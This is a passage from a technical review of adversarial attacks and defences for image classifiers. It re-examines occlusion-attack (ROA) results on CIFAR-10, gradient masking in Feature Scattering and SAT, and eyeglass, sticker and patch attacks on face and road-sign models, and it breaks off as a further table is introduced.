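The searches can reasonably be compared in two ways. The first is how many more percentage points of accuracy a model loses when the attacker switches from the guided to the exhaustive search. The second is how many successes the guided search achieves for every hundred by the exhaustive search, where the success rate is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack. With a 5 by 5 window on the natural model, the guided search succeeds on 40.0 per cent of all test images and the exhaustive search on 57.5 per cent, a ratio of 70 to 100.

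| Training | Points lost: 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 | 11×11 | Guided successes per 100 exhaustive: 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 | 11×11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 17.5 | 21.3 | 18.7 | 10.6 | 70 | 72 | 79 | 89 |
| Mądry | 13.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 75 | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| TRADES | 10.6 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 77 | 96 | 90 | 95 |
| Feature Scattering | 17.4 | 14.0 | 22.0 | 20.1 | 57 | 71 | 68 | 74 |
| SAT | 18.3 | 14.4 | 23.1 | 19.5 | 50 | 66 | 63 | 72 |

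By either measure, and at every window size, the shortlist weakens the attack more on the natural model than on Mądry's or the TRADES model. On average, the attack loses 17.0 points on the natural model, 7.7 on Mądry's and 6.1 on the TRADES model. This difference reverses the ranking.

Naseer and colleagues did not investigate the cause. One hypothesis is that input gradients are less reliable for finding damaging windows on naturally trained networks. The shortlist would then often miss the most damaging positions for the grey rectangle, which the exhaustive search would find.

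### Evidence on the gradient hypothesis

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether large input gradients mark informative pixels. They ranked the pixel values of each image by the size of the input gradient. They then made two versions of the dataset, one keeping only the top-ranked values and one keeping only the bottom-ranked values, with everything else set to zero, and trained a fresh network on each. If large gradients do mark informative pixels, the network trained on the top-ranked values should be more accurate.

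On CIFAR-10, with gradients from a naturally trained ResNet-50, a new network was less accurate when trained on the pixels with the largest gradients than on those with the smallest, whenever the datasets kept under 40 per cent of the values. With gradients from adversarially trained networks, the largest-gradient pixels gave the higher accuracy, and the difference grew with the ε used in training.

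A second experiment is closer to occlusion. Shah and colleagues built images from two blocks stacked in random order. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label, and the other held a meaningless pattern. The natural networks had large gradients on both blocks, yet blanking out the meaningless block left nearly every prediction unchanged. For these networks, a gradient shortlist could therefore fill up with windows where a flat rectangle has almost no effect. The adversarially trained networks had large gradients only on the digit.

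Shah and colleagues call the cause "feature leakage", meaning that the gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other images. When they always put the digit in the top block, the natural networks' gradients marked it correctly. They also proved that, for a simplified dataset, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer has a solution whose gradient is equally large at every place where the informative feature could have been.

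This supports the hypothesis but doesn't settle it, because the experiment on real images ranked single colour values, whereas ROA adds up squared gradients over a window. The experiment also measured how much information the pixels carry, not how much damage an attacker can do there. In the two-block images, a large gradient on the meaningless block might even help an attacker, since drawing a false digit there could change the answer. ROA would discard that position at the next stage, because its grey test mainly measures the effect of hiding what is in the window.

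Feature Scattering and SAT are harder to explain with this hypothesis. Both train against noise of at most 8/255, as Mądry's method does, so the hypothesis predicts small losses for them too. But they lose about 18 and 19 points on average, slightly more than the natural model. They look less unusual by a third measure, the share of images surviving the guided search that the exhaustive search then breaks (a net figure, since a few images might survive only the exhaustive search). At 11 by 11 that share is 82 per cent for natural training, 62 for Feature Scattering, 57 for Mądry's method, 55 for TRADES and 46 for SAT, and natural training also has the highest share at the other three sizes. The natural model therefore fares worse than Mądry's and TRADES on every measure, but whether it fares worse than the other two depends on the measure. Gradients may also mislead attacks on the Feature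 Scattering and SAT models for reasons specific to those models.

Another possible explanation is that the natural network has only a few positions where a grey rectangle does serious harm, while Mądry's network has many. Any short list of positions, even a random one, would then miss the harmful ones more often on the natural network, even if the gradients were equally good on both. Overlap between windows makes this worse. With a stride of 2, neighbouring 5 by 5 windows share 15 of their 25 pixels and so have similar gradient scores, so the top ten corners may all sit around the same spot. To distinguish between the two explanations, an evaluator could compare the gradient shortlist with a random one of equal length on each model, and count how often each list contains the corner that the exhaustive search picks.

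### Allowing for clean accuracy

Without occlusion, the natural model has 96.0 per cent accuracy and TRADES has 84.9 per cent, so part of the difference between their scores under attack comes from their clean accuracy. Dividing each score by the model's clean accuracy gives roughly the share of its correct answers that remain correct under attack.

| Training | Guided 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 | 11×11 | Exhaustive 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 | 11×11 |
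|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58.3 | 44.1 | 28.4 | 13.5 | 40.1 | 21.9 | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| Mądry | 54.4 | 34.2 | 17.7 | 8.1 | 38.9 | 27.3 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| TRADES | 58.7 | 35.9 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 46.2 | 33.0 | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| Feature Scattering | 73.9 | 62.4 | 49.2 | 36.2 | 54.6 | 46.9 | 24.8 | 13.9 |
| SAT | 80.1 | 70.1 | 58.1 | 45.7 | 60.5 | 54.7 | 33.3 | 24.8 |

Measuring the share of correct answers each model keeps under attack changes the comparison most for small windows. Under the guided search at 5 by 5, TRADES keeps a slightly larger share than natural training, so the natural model's 6.2-point lead there came from its higher clean accuracy. At the three larger sizes, the natural model still keeps the larger share under that search. Under the exhaustive search at 5 by 5, TRADES keeps 46.2 per cent of its correct answers and natural training 40.1, which suggests that training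 against faint noise may give a little protection against small windows. This doesn't make up for the 11.1 points of clean accuracy that TRADES loses, because it classifies only 0.7 per cent more of the test images correctly under the exhaustive 5 by 5 attack.

### Two claims about large windows

Naseer and colleagues write that as the window grows, the robustness of Mądry's method and TRADES comes to match that of natural training. This suggests that the two methods start with an advantage, but the scores give little evidence of one. Under the guided search, both start behind natural training and fall further behind in relative terms. Mądry's score drops from 84 per cent of the natural model's at 5 by 5 to 54 per cent at 11 by 11. Under the exhaustive search, the three models are within a point of each other at 9 by 9 and 11 by 11, but TRADES was already within a point of natural training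 at 5 by 5, and Mądry's model was 4.7 points behind. Only the irregular 7 by 7 scores show any sign of an early advantage. The models also have little room to differ once every score is below 9 per cent.

The second claim is that SAT is 84 per cent more robust than Feature Scattering and 620 per cent more robust than TRADES at 11 by 11. Both figures come from ratios of exhaustive scores, 23.1 to 12.5 (1.85) and 23.1 to 3.2 (7.2). The arithmetic is right apart from rounding, but the denominators are small, so a small change in them alters the percentages a lot. If TRADES had scored 4.2 instead of 3.2, the gain would be 450 per cent. In percentage points, SAT leads Feature Scattering by 10.6 and TRADES by 19.9. At 7 by 7 its lead over TRADES is larger, at 23.0 points, but the relative gain is only 82 per cent. At 11 by 11, TRADES is either already wrong or fooled by the attack on 96.8 per cent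 of images, and SAT on 76.9 per cent.

They attribute SAT's lead to a smooth loss surface, on which the loss changes gradually as the image changes, so an attacker needs a large distortion. To support this, they compared the statistics of each network's internal features on clean images and on images attacked with 100 steps of PGD. The difference was 0.74 for SAT and 8.8 for Mądry's model. That test used norm-bounded noise, so it does not show how the features respond to a window, which is already a large distortion.

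### Settings the paper leaves out

Naseer and colleagues don't report the stride, the shortlist length, the number or size of PGD steps, or any limit on changes inside the window. They also don't report the number of test images for this experiment or any spread over repeated runs.

The stride and the shortlist length largely determine how much the two searches can differ. With the settings Wu and colleagues used for road signs (stride 2, shortlist of 10), a 5 by 5 window fits at 196 positions and the guided search tests 5 per cent of them. With their settings for faces (stride 5, shortlist of 30), the window fits at only 36 positions and the guided search tests 30 of them. The two searches would then be nearly the same, so gaps of 11 to 18 points at 5 by 5 suggest settings closer to those for road signs. The number of PGD steps affects the scores in both halves of the table, since too few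 steps would make every model look more robust than it is.

Without repeated runs, it is unclear whether the small gaps would persist after retraining. If the attack covered all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, scores near 40 per cent would each have a standard error of about half a point from the choice of images alone. Chance could then easily produce the gaps between TRADES and natural training, which are 0.7 points at 5 by 5 and 0.2 points at 9 by 9. The leads of Feature Scattering and SAT are far too large to come from chance in the choice of images.

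The paper also offers limited evidence of variation between training runs. In its table of faint-noise attacks, the clean accuracies of the natural and Mądry models are 95.6 and 85.7 per cent, not 96.0 and 86.8. Those two rows are identical to ones Zhang and Wang published, so Naseer and colleagues probably took them from there and ran ROA on other models. Two models trained by nominally the same method therefore differed by up to 1.1 points on clean images, which is larger than three of the four gaps between TRADES and natural training under the exhaustive search.

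### Other scores on small images

Shao, Perera and colleagues (2022), in *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning*, also tested ROA on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a 200-class set of small images drawn from ImageNet. They studied classifiers that must also recognise when an image belongs to none of the classes they were trained on, so they trained on only 6 CIFAR-10 classes and 20 TinyImageNet classes. The figures are accuracy on these known classes, with the spread over three different choices of classes.

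| Model and test | CIFAR-10, 6 classes | TinyImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Natural training, clean images | 93.1 ± 1.8 | 56.8 ± 3.6 |
| Natural training, ROA | 32.9 ± 3.5 | 12.8 ± 3.9 |
| Adversarial training, ROA | 87.5 ± 3.0 | 60.3 ± 1.1 |
| Shao and colleagues' method, ROA | 89.6 ± 2.4 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |

Shao and colleagues report that adversarial training raises accuracy under ROA by 55 points on CIFAR-10, while Naseer and colleagues found almost no gain from Mądry's method or TRADES. These results may not conflict, because Shao and colleagues do not give the window size, the type of search or the attack used to train the models in this test. In their experiments with faint noise, they used the same attack settings for training and testing. If they did the same here, the models were trained on ROA itself.

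The TinyImageNet scores suggest that the adversarially trained model was trained on the occlusion attack itself. It scores 60.3 per cent under attack, more than the natural model scores on clean images. The same thing happened with a one-step noise attack that Shao and colleagues had used in training the model, where it scored 66.6 per cent. This can happen when a model has been trained on the attack, for instance through label leaking, but is unlikely otherwise. The 87.5 per cent score is therefore poor evidence about classifiers trained only against faint noise.

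Adversarial training can lower accuracy under attack when the training set is small. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on small samples, for example 50 images per class, using a simplified version of the window attack during training.

More recent measurements come from attacks that see only the classifier's output probabilities. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, covered parts of an image with thin rotated rectangles, each of a single colour. The attacker tries random strokes, keeps whichever lowers the probability of the original answer most, and later replaces strokes one at a time. At a nominal 5 per cent of the image, the attack changed the answer of a ResNet-50 on all 500 CIFAR-10 test images, after 56 queries on average. (The limit applies to the average over a batch, so some images may have had more than 5 per cent covered.)

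Strokes can lie far apart, so comparing them with a single window is unfair. The same table also includes Patch-RS, a random search for one contiguous patch, which succeeded on 97.8 per cent of the images. A 7 by 7 window covers 4.8 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image, and at that size the exhaustive version of ROA left the natural model with 22 per cent of its correct answers. Patch-RS left about 2 per cent, without using gradients. The networks and test images differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the gap is wide enough that even the exhaustive scores may be far above the true robust accuracy.

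Gupta and colleagues also attacked three versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a nominal 2 per cent. The attack succeeded on 98.4 per cent of images against the standard network, with an average of 796 queries. It succeeded on every image against the other two, averaging 381 queries for the network trained against L2 noise and 243 for the one trained against L-infinity noise. The standard network's average counts each failed attack as the full 10,000 queries, but without the failures it would still be about 650. The networks trained against faint noise therefore took fewer queries to fool, which is consistent with the guided scores on CIFAR-10. This may be partly because they give their first answer a lower probability, so a smaller change to the image can alter it.

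## Whether the two best CIFAR-10 scores reflect gradient masking

Feature Scattering and SAT kept far more of their accuracy under ROA than the other three classifiers. Either they resist windows better or ROA is worse at finding their errors. ROA fills its window using PGD, which follows the input gradient, so a classifier whose gradients lead PGD away from its errors scores too high. Later attacks with faint noise removed about two fifths of Feature Scattering's reported robust accuracy. No comparable test of SAT appears to be public, but like Feature Scattering, it trains with single-step attacks and label smoothing.

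### How gradients can mislead an attack

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, describes gradient masking as a state in which a network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples. Unlike a robust network, a masked network still has adversarial examples close to the image, but its gradient doesn't point toward them. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction. For undefended networks it rose quickly and stayed high, and for robust ones it rose slowly. For masked networks it rose sharply near the image and then fell, so a single large step landed beyond the peak.

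Gradient masking can arise without anyone designing it. Adversarial training lowers the loss on attacked images, and a network can do this either by resisting the attack or by making the attack produce weak images. The second is easiest when the training attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one PGD step of the full permitted size. Gomes trained a network with FGSM at a limit of 16/255. It classified 71 per cent of clean images correctly, 77 per cent after an FGSM attack at 8/255, and none after PGD.

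### The case for SAT

Naseer and colleagues based their smooth-surface explanation on how little PGD changes SAT's internal features. Their measure of that change, the "correlation loss", was far lower for SAT than for Mądry's model. But gradient masking would also explain this result, because if masking makes PGD fail on SAT, the images PGD produces will barely disturb SAT's features and the correlation loss will be low.

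They also ran three sanity checks for masking, using accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table includes Zhang and Wang's scores for comparison.

| Attack | Mądry | Feature Scattering | SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 54.9 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| PGD, 100 steps, cross-entropy | 44.8 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| PGD, 100 steps, margin loss | 45.4 | 60.6 | 71.8 |
| PGD images made on a natural model | – | 89.0 | 91.5 |
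| PGD images made on a Feature Scattering model | – | 80.0 | 83.5 |

The first check compares direct attacks with transferred ones, which the attacker computes on another network. A transferred attack uses less information about the target model, so it should do less damage. SAT passes this check with PGD but fails it with a version of PGD that adds momentum. The direct attack left 82.8 per cent accuracy, while images transferred from the Feature Scattering model left 81.6. The gap is small, and the paper does not give the number of steps for the transferred attack, so this is only weak evidence of gradient masking.

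The second check is that an attack with many small steps should lower accuracy more than an attack with one large step, and it does. The third is that accuracy should fall to zero as the noise limit grows. Naseer and colleagues report that SAT's accuracy falls in a similar way to Feature Scattering's.

That comparison is no longer reassuring, because Feature Scattering passed the same transfer check and stronger attacks later broke it. Zhang and Wang ran the check with adversarial images made on an undefended model and on a second model trained with their method. Accuracy stayed between 79.8 and 89.0 per cent, well above its accuracy under direct PGD, and they concluded that training had found a sound solution.

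The margin loss is the highest wrong label's score minus the true label's score, so it is positive exactly when the classifier errs. In the table's third row, switching PGD from cross-entropy to this loss lowers accuracy by 6.7 points for SAT and 8.0 for Feature Scattering, but raises it by 0.6 for Mądry's model. Cross-entropy is therefore a poor guide to errors on the two models with the best window scores. ROA also uses cross-entropy, so it may have the same problem, which the checks don't cover.

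### Label smoothing and single-step training

Four of SAT's five authors returned to the subject two years later. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, proposed that label smoothing can cause masking. Ordinary training pushes the network to give the true label a probability of 1. With label smoothing of strength δ and N classes, the target is

$$\hat{y}_{\text{true}} = 1-\delta, \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{other}} = \frac{\delta}{N-1}$$

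Feature Scattering uses δ = 0.5, so its training target on CIFAR-10 is a probability of 0.5 for the true label and about 0.056 for each of the other nine labels.

To test the idea, they built a training method called Mask-AT:

1. Add random noise of up to η × 8/255 to every value of a training image.
2. Take one FGSM step.
3. Clip the result to within 8/255 of the original image.
4. Train on it with smoothed labels.

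Without smoothing, the resulting networks were fragile under PGD with 20 steps, and larger values of η made them more so. When they then fixed η at 6 and raised δ from 0 to 0.75, accuracy under the same attack rose from 0 to about 75 per cent. Most of the effect disappeared when they replaced the single training step with ten, as in Mądry's method.

Mask-AT is unlikely to produce real robustness. At η = 6, the noise reaches 48/255 in either direction. If the FGSM step is 8/255, clipping sets two thirds of the values to the upper or lower limit, and the noise alone determines which, so the network trains mostly on random noise.

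Their mathematical argument is weaker than the experiment. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a label's score is p − ŷ, where p is the predicted probability. Smoothing can make this gradient larger, although they say it always makes it smaller. If p = 0.95 for the true label, the gradient is −0.05 with ordinary labels and +0.45 with δ = 0.5. Smoothing does remove the pressure to raise the true label's probability above 1 − δ. They infer that the loss surface becomes smooth close to the training images, while adversarial examples remain a little further away.

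### An attack with a guide

The same paper introduces an attack that takes directions from a second network. The attacker wants to fool f and has a surrogate h, trained by a method that does not cause masking. (They mostly used a TRADES model.) Write x for the clean image, x̃ for the attacked one, and S for the cosine similarity between two vectors of scores. One part of the attack's loss is

$$\ell_{cd} = -\log\frac{e^{S(f(\tilde{x}),\,h(\tilde{x}))}}{e^{S(f(x),\,f(\tilde{x}))}+e^{S(f(\tilde{x}),\,h(\tilde{x}))}}$$

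Lowering ℓ_cd moves f's scores away from their clean values and towards the surrogate's. ℓ_nce is a cross-entropy computed after multiplying f's scores by h's, entry by entry, and dividing by the length of f's score vector. The attacker maximises ℓ_nce − ℓ_cd with ordinary PGD steps and clips the result to the usual limit. An image counts as a success only if f misclassifies it, so using the surrogate cannot produce false successes.

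The scores are accuracy at 8/255, after 100 steps of each PGD attack or 50 steps of the guided attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10: PGD | Margin loss | Guided | CIFAR-100: PGD | Margin loss | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 46.8 | 45.8 | 44.7 | 25.6 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
| TRADES | 53.1 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 25.4 |
| Feature Scattering | 68.6 | 60.6 | 40.9 | 42.0 | 24.6 | 1.1 |
| Mask-AT | 72.9 | 64.6 | 29.7 | 39.5 | 25.2 | 1.6 |

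On CIFAR-10, Feature Scattering's accuracy drops from well above that of Mądry's method to below it. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it falls almost to zero. The accuracy of Mądry's model and the TRADES model barely changes, although both of these versions used label smoothing at δ = 0.5. This suggests that the drop comes from combining label smoothing with single-step training, not from smoothing alone. The attack is less revealing on a dataset of house-number photographs, where the margin loss had already cut Feature Scattering's accuracy to 19.3 per cent and guidance lowered it only to 19.0.

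Naseer and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image supported the true label. On masked models, the maps changed much less after PGD than after the guided attack, although both attacks had the same noise limit. SAT's correlation loss is weak for this reason, because a small internal change after PGD can simply mean that PGD failed.

### AutoAttack and the masking metrics

Croce and Hein (2020) had already found the problem in Feature Scattering through independent testing. Their paper, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combines four attacks into AutoAttack, which counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls and resume from the best image so far. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients.

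One of the PGD versions uses cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" are the scores z before conversion to probabilities:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here y is the true label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Because of the division, multiplying all of a network's scores by a constant does not weaken the attack. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong labels, one at a time.

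Zhang and Wang reported 60.6 per cent robust accuracy for Feature Scattering. AutoAttack reduced it to 36.6, compared with 44.0 for Mądry's model. On Feature Scattering, the cross-entropy version of AutoAttack's gradient attack left 64.4 per cent accuracy and the targeted DLR version left 37.3. On Mądry's model, they left 44.8 and 44.3. The improved step rule did not help against Feature Scattering when the attack maximised cross-entropy. Square Attack alone left 59.1 per cent, so an evaluator who relied on this gradient-free attack would hardly have noticed the weakness.

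Gomes looked for measurements that would detect masking without such strong attacks. Among eleven published CIFAR-10 defences, Feature Scattering was one of two that showed clear signs of it. Its accuracy was 71.5 per cent under FGSM, 67.5 under PGD and 39.0 under AutoAttack. Doubling the noise limit to 16/255 lowered its accuracy under PGD by only 6 points, compared with 26 to 34 points for the nine defences without these signs. The scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of about 200 images, but that is enough to show differences this large.

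One of the most useful measurements is the cosine similarity between the change that FGSM makes to an image and the change that PGD makes, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. It was 0.48 for Feature Scattering and 0.65 to 0.77 for the nine others. An evaluator could compute it quickly for SAT. A low value does not prove masking, though, because naturally trained networks scored about 0.07 even though PGD fools them easily.

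That low value is also relevant to ROA's position search, which shortlists positions using the gradient at the unmodified image. On naturally trained models, this gradient is a poor predictor of where an attack will end up. This supports the hypothesis that the shortlist works worse on these models because their gradients are less reliable, though the measurement concerns faint noise over the whole image rather than an occluding rectangle.

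### What follows for SAT

SAT takes a single attack step in training and uses label smoothing. Naseer and colleagues cite Feature Scattering for the smoothing but do not say how strong they made it. The single step, the smoothing and the drop under the margin loss make masking a reasonable suspicion, but it is still an inference. SAT also trains with a margin penalty and aims its noise at images from other classes, which might produce real robustness, and the 2022 experiments with the guided attack did not include SAT.

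SAT's 71.8 per cent accuracy under the margin-loss attack is also surprisingly high, because the SAT paper mentions no training data beyond the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, the fourth- and fifth-placed models score 71.07 and 70.69 per cent, and they are larger networks trained with 50 million additional synthetic images. For SAT to match them, a small change in training would have to raise accuracy under attack as much as all those images do. It seems more likely that SAT's score is an overestimate, although the published scores don't show by how much.

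### From faint noise to windows

None of these attacks used a window, and a model can be fragile against noise but still resist occlusion to some extent. For example, the naturally trained classifier has no accuracy left after PGD at 8/255, but it classifies 38.5 per cent of images correctly under the exhaustive 5 by 5 attack. The AutoAttack result shows that maximising cross-entropy with PGD, as ROA does, can fail badly on the Feature Scattering model, but it does not show that the model's window scores are wrong.

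The size of ROA's changes could make the failure less or more severe. If masking comes from a loss surface that is smooth only near the training images, ROA may avoid it, because a grey rectangle is already a large change and a single step of ROA moves each value by 4/255 to 32/255. But training with faint noise barely constrains the loss that far from natural images, and the gradients there could be misleading in other ways.

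Label smoothing may also weaken ROA even if the gradients are sound, because the window with the highest loss need not change the model's prediction. This seems more likely in models trained to spread their probability over all the labels, and the exhaustive search does not prevent it.

Feature Scattering's score under full AutoAttack is 57 per cent of its score under the cross-entropy version. If its exhaustive ROA score at 5 by 5 were too high by the same factor, it would fall from 49.1 to about 28 per cent, below both Mądry's model and TRADES. At 11 by 11 it would fall from 12.5 to about 7 per cent and still be higher than both. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor for windows, but an error of this size would change the ranking for small windows.

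### Tests that would settle it

Naseer and colleagues have released trained SAT models with instructions for running ROA on them, so other researchers could test the scores directly. The simplest test would run the classifier with a grey 5 by 5 window at each of its 784 positions and count the image as broken if any position changes the prediction. This needs no gradients and gives an exact result for grey content. If SAT still leads by a wide margin, it is more robust to hidden evidence. The test would not show whether it is also more robust to misleading content, because a small further drop under PGD could mean either real resistance or a failed attack.

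A gradient-free attack inside the window would help to show whether the scores reflect gradient masking. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes the colour of a randomly placed square, keeps the change if it lowers the true label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label, and uses smaller squares as the search goes on. Inside a window, the attacker could let each square take any valid colour. The method has exposed masking before. On one defence for handwritten digits, a single PGD run left 70.6 per cent accuracy, 10,000 runs left 5.0, and one Square Attack run left 2.6. Square Attack did poorly against Feature Scattering, so a failure against SAT would not rule out masking. But a 5 by 5 window has only 75 values to search, compared with 3,072 in the whole image, so random search should have a better chance there.

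The evaluator should also change the loss to targeted DLR, which exposed most of Feature Scattering's weakness to noise. Using it in ROA requires only a different objective and one run for each wrong label. The guided attack needs slightly more work, because the evaluator would have to multiply its update by the window's mask and choose a surrogate whose gradients are useful for windows. A model trained on faint noise may not provide such gradients.

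Restarts, which are extra PGD runs from random colours, are easy to add and can strengthen patch attacks considerably, but they are less dependable against gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Mądry's handwritten-digit model with L2 noise, which it was not trained to resist. Going from 1 to 100 restarts cut its accuracy from 69.2 to 36.0 per cent, but a single run of Square Attack cut it to 2.4 per cent.

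All five CIFAR-10 models should be tested with the same attacks, because how the accuracy losses vary between models matters as much as their size. If accuracy falls sharply for SAT and Feature Scattering but hardly changes for Mądry's model and TRADES, gradient masking is the likely cause, as it was for noise. If accuracy falls by similar amounts for all five, ROA was too weak in general and the ranking may stay the same.

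## Norm-trained face and traffic-sign classifiers under eyeglasses, stickers and patches

On CIFAR-10, norm training (training against faint noise) seemed to help or harm a classifier under a window attack depending on how the attacker searched for the window's position. Wu and colleagues also tested norm training on faces and road signs, using digital versions of the eyeglass, sticker and patch attacks instead of ROA. Under patches, it made the face classifiers much worse at the smallest size and better at the largest ones. On road signs, the best norm-trained model did better than the naturally trained model at every size.

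### The images and the networks

The faces came from VGGFace, a collection of 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people. Wu and colleagues chose ten of these people and used 3,178 photographs for training, 922 for validation and 470 for testing. They took a large network already trained on VGGFace and replaced its final layers with new ones for the ten people. After natural training, the network recognised 99.4 per cent of the test photographs.

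The signs came from LISA, a dataset of 47 types of American road signs. Wu and colleagues kept the 16 types with the best images, which gave 3,509 images for training and 1,148 for validation, all 32 by 32 pixels. Their classifier, LISA-CNN, has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) attacks the same network. Wu and colleagues tested the sticker attack on 40 stop-sign images from the validation set.

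### Training with a growing bound

Wu and colleagues first used Mądry's method with L-infinity bounds of 4 and 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, and either 7 or 50 PGD steps. At a bound of 16, training made no progress. To train with larger bounds, they used curriculum adversarial training, which starts with a weak attack and strengthens it in stages.

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, kept the bound fixed and raised the number of PGD steps whenever validation accuracy had not improved for ten passes through the data. They found that the network lost its resistance to the earlier, weaker attacks, so they mixed attacks of every strength used so far into each batch. Wu and colleagues raised the bound instead. They trained a network at a bound of 4, then continued training it at 8, 16 and 32.

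### Randomized smoothing

The other defence, randomized smoothing, changes how a classifier makes its prediction. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier g in terms of an ordinary classifier f:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

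The noise η is Gaussian and independent for every pixel value, with standard deviation σ on the scale from 0 to 1. Training usually adds the same noise so that f can recognise noisy images.

Smoothing comes with a proof. Suppose f gives the most common answer with probability p_A on the noisy copies and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then no change to the image with an L2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

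can alter g's prediction. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.64.

Nobody can compute the two probabilities exactly for a neural network, so they are estimated from samples, and the guarantee holds with high probability. Wu and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per prediction and tried σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Even if all 1,000 samples give the same answer, one can be 99.9 per cent confident only that p_A exceeds 0.993. At σ = 1 this gives a radius of about 2.5, enough to cover two pixels switching from black to white. An attacker who controls eyeglass frames covering 6.5 per cent of a face photograph can always make a change of length 49 or more. The guarantee therefore does not cover the frames, though the smoothed classifier might still resist them in practice.

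### Eyeglass frames

For the eyeglass attack, Wu and colleagues used the same frame shape as Sharif and colleagues. The attacker tries five starting colours, keeps the one with the highest loss, and then follows the gradient inside the frames for up to 300 steps. The attack is untargeted and computes new colours for each photograph.

None of the adversarially trained models was very robust beyond 20 steps. The most robust were those trained at a bound of 8, with 7 or 50 PGD steps, but they also misclassified many clean photographs. In the later patch experiments, models with these settings recognised only 66.5 and 53.7 per cent of clean faces, compared with 99.3 per cent for the naturally trained model. Such error rates would make a face recognition system of little use even without an attack.

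### Stickers on stop signs

The sticker attack fills a fixed set of small rectangles on the sign, in the layout that Eykholt and colleagues used. The table gives the percentage of the 40 stop signs that each model still recognised, with the best setting for each defence.

| Model | No attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 25 |
| Curriculum, bound 16 | 97.5 | 57.5 | 45 | 42.5 |
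| Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 100 | 70 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

After 1,000 steps, the natural model recognised 10 signs, the curriculum model 17 and the smoothed model 25. The smoothed model failed to recognise more than a third of the signs, but it recognised two and a half times as many as the natural model. The first version of the paper therefore overstated this result when it described conventional defences as "largely ineffective" against eyeglasses and stickers.

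With 40 images, each sign counts for 2.5 points. If the two sets of errors were independent, the standard error of the 17.5-point gap between curriculum and natural training would be about 10 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The 37.5-point gap for smoothing is less likely to be. Wu and colleagues also used attack results to pick the best of several bounds and noise levels, which tends to overstate the robustness of both defences. A majority vote gives an attacker no useful gradient, so the attacker has to average gradients over many noisy copies. An attack that averages too few of them makes smoothing look more robust than it is.

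### Patches of different sizes

The patch attack follows Brown and colleagues but uses a square patch instead of a round one, and is meant to make the classifier output one chosen class. Wu and colleagues varied the patch's area from 5 to 25 per cent of the image. Its sides are about 50 to 112 pixels long on a face photograph and about 7 to 16 on a road sign. The scores are the percentage of images classified correctly.

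| Model | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Faces** | | | | | | |
| Natural | 99.3 | 80.7 | 41.2 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 5.7 |
| Mądry's method, bound 4, 50 steps | 90.3 | 57.4 | 53.6 | 36.0 | 28.9 | 16.1 |
| Curriculum, bound 16 | 94.2 | 48.3 | 34.4 | 28.9 | 23.5 | 19.2 |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 97.7 | 81.1 | 58.8 | 33.9 | 26.5 | 14.7 |
| Smoothing, σ = 1 | 98.8 | 62.0 | 36.3 | 33.8 | 24.7 | 16.0 |
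| **Road signs** | | | | | | |
| Natural | 98.4 | 75.9 | 58.6 | 40.7 | 33.1 | 22.5 |
| Curriculum, bound 16 | 96.8 | 86.9 | 70.2 | 66.1 | 51.1 | 40.8 |
| Curriculum, bound 32 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 51.6 | 45.4 | 37.4 | 27.8 |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 95.4 | 83.3 | 68.2 | 53.9 | 48.8 | 33.1 |

On faces, curriculum training at bound 16 scores 32 points below natural training when the occlusion covers 5 per cent of the area, but 14 points above it at 20 per cent. On traffic signs, the same method scores higher than natural training at every size, by 11 points at the smallest and 25 points at 15 per cent.

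The reversal on faces holds for more than one model. Wu and colleagues trained eight face models and six sign models against L-infinity noise, using either Mądry's method or the curriculum. The next table shows how many of them beat natural training.

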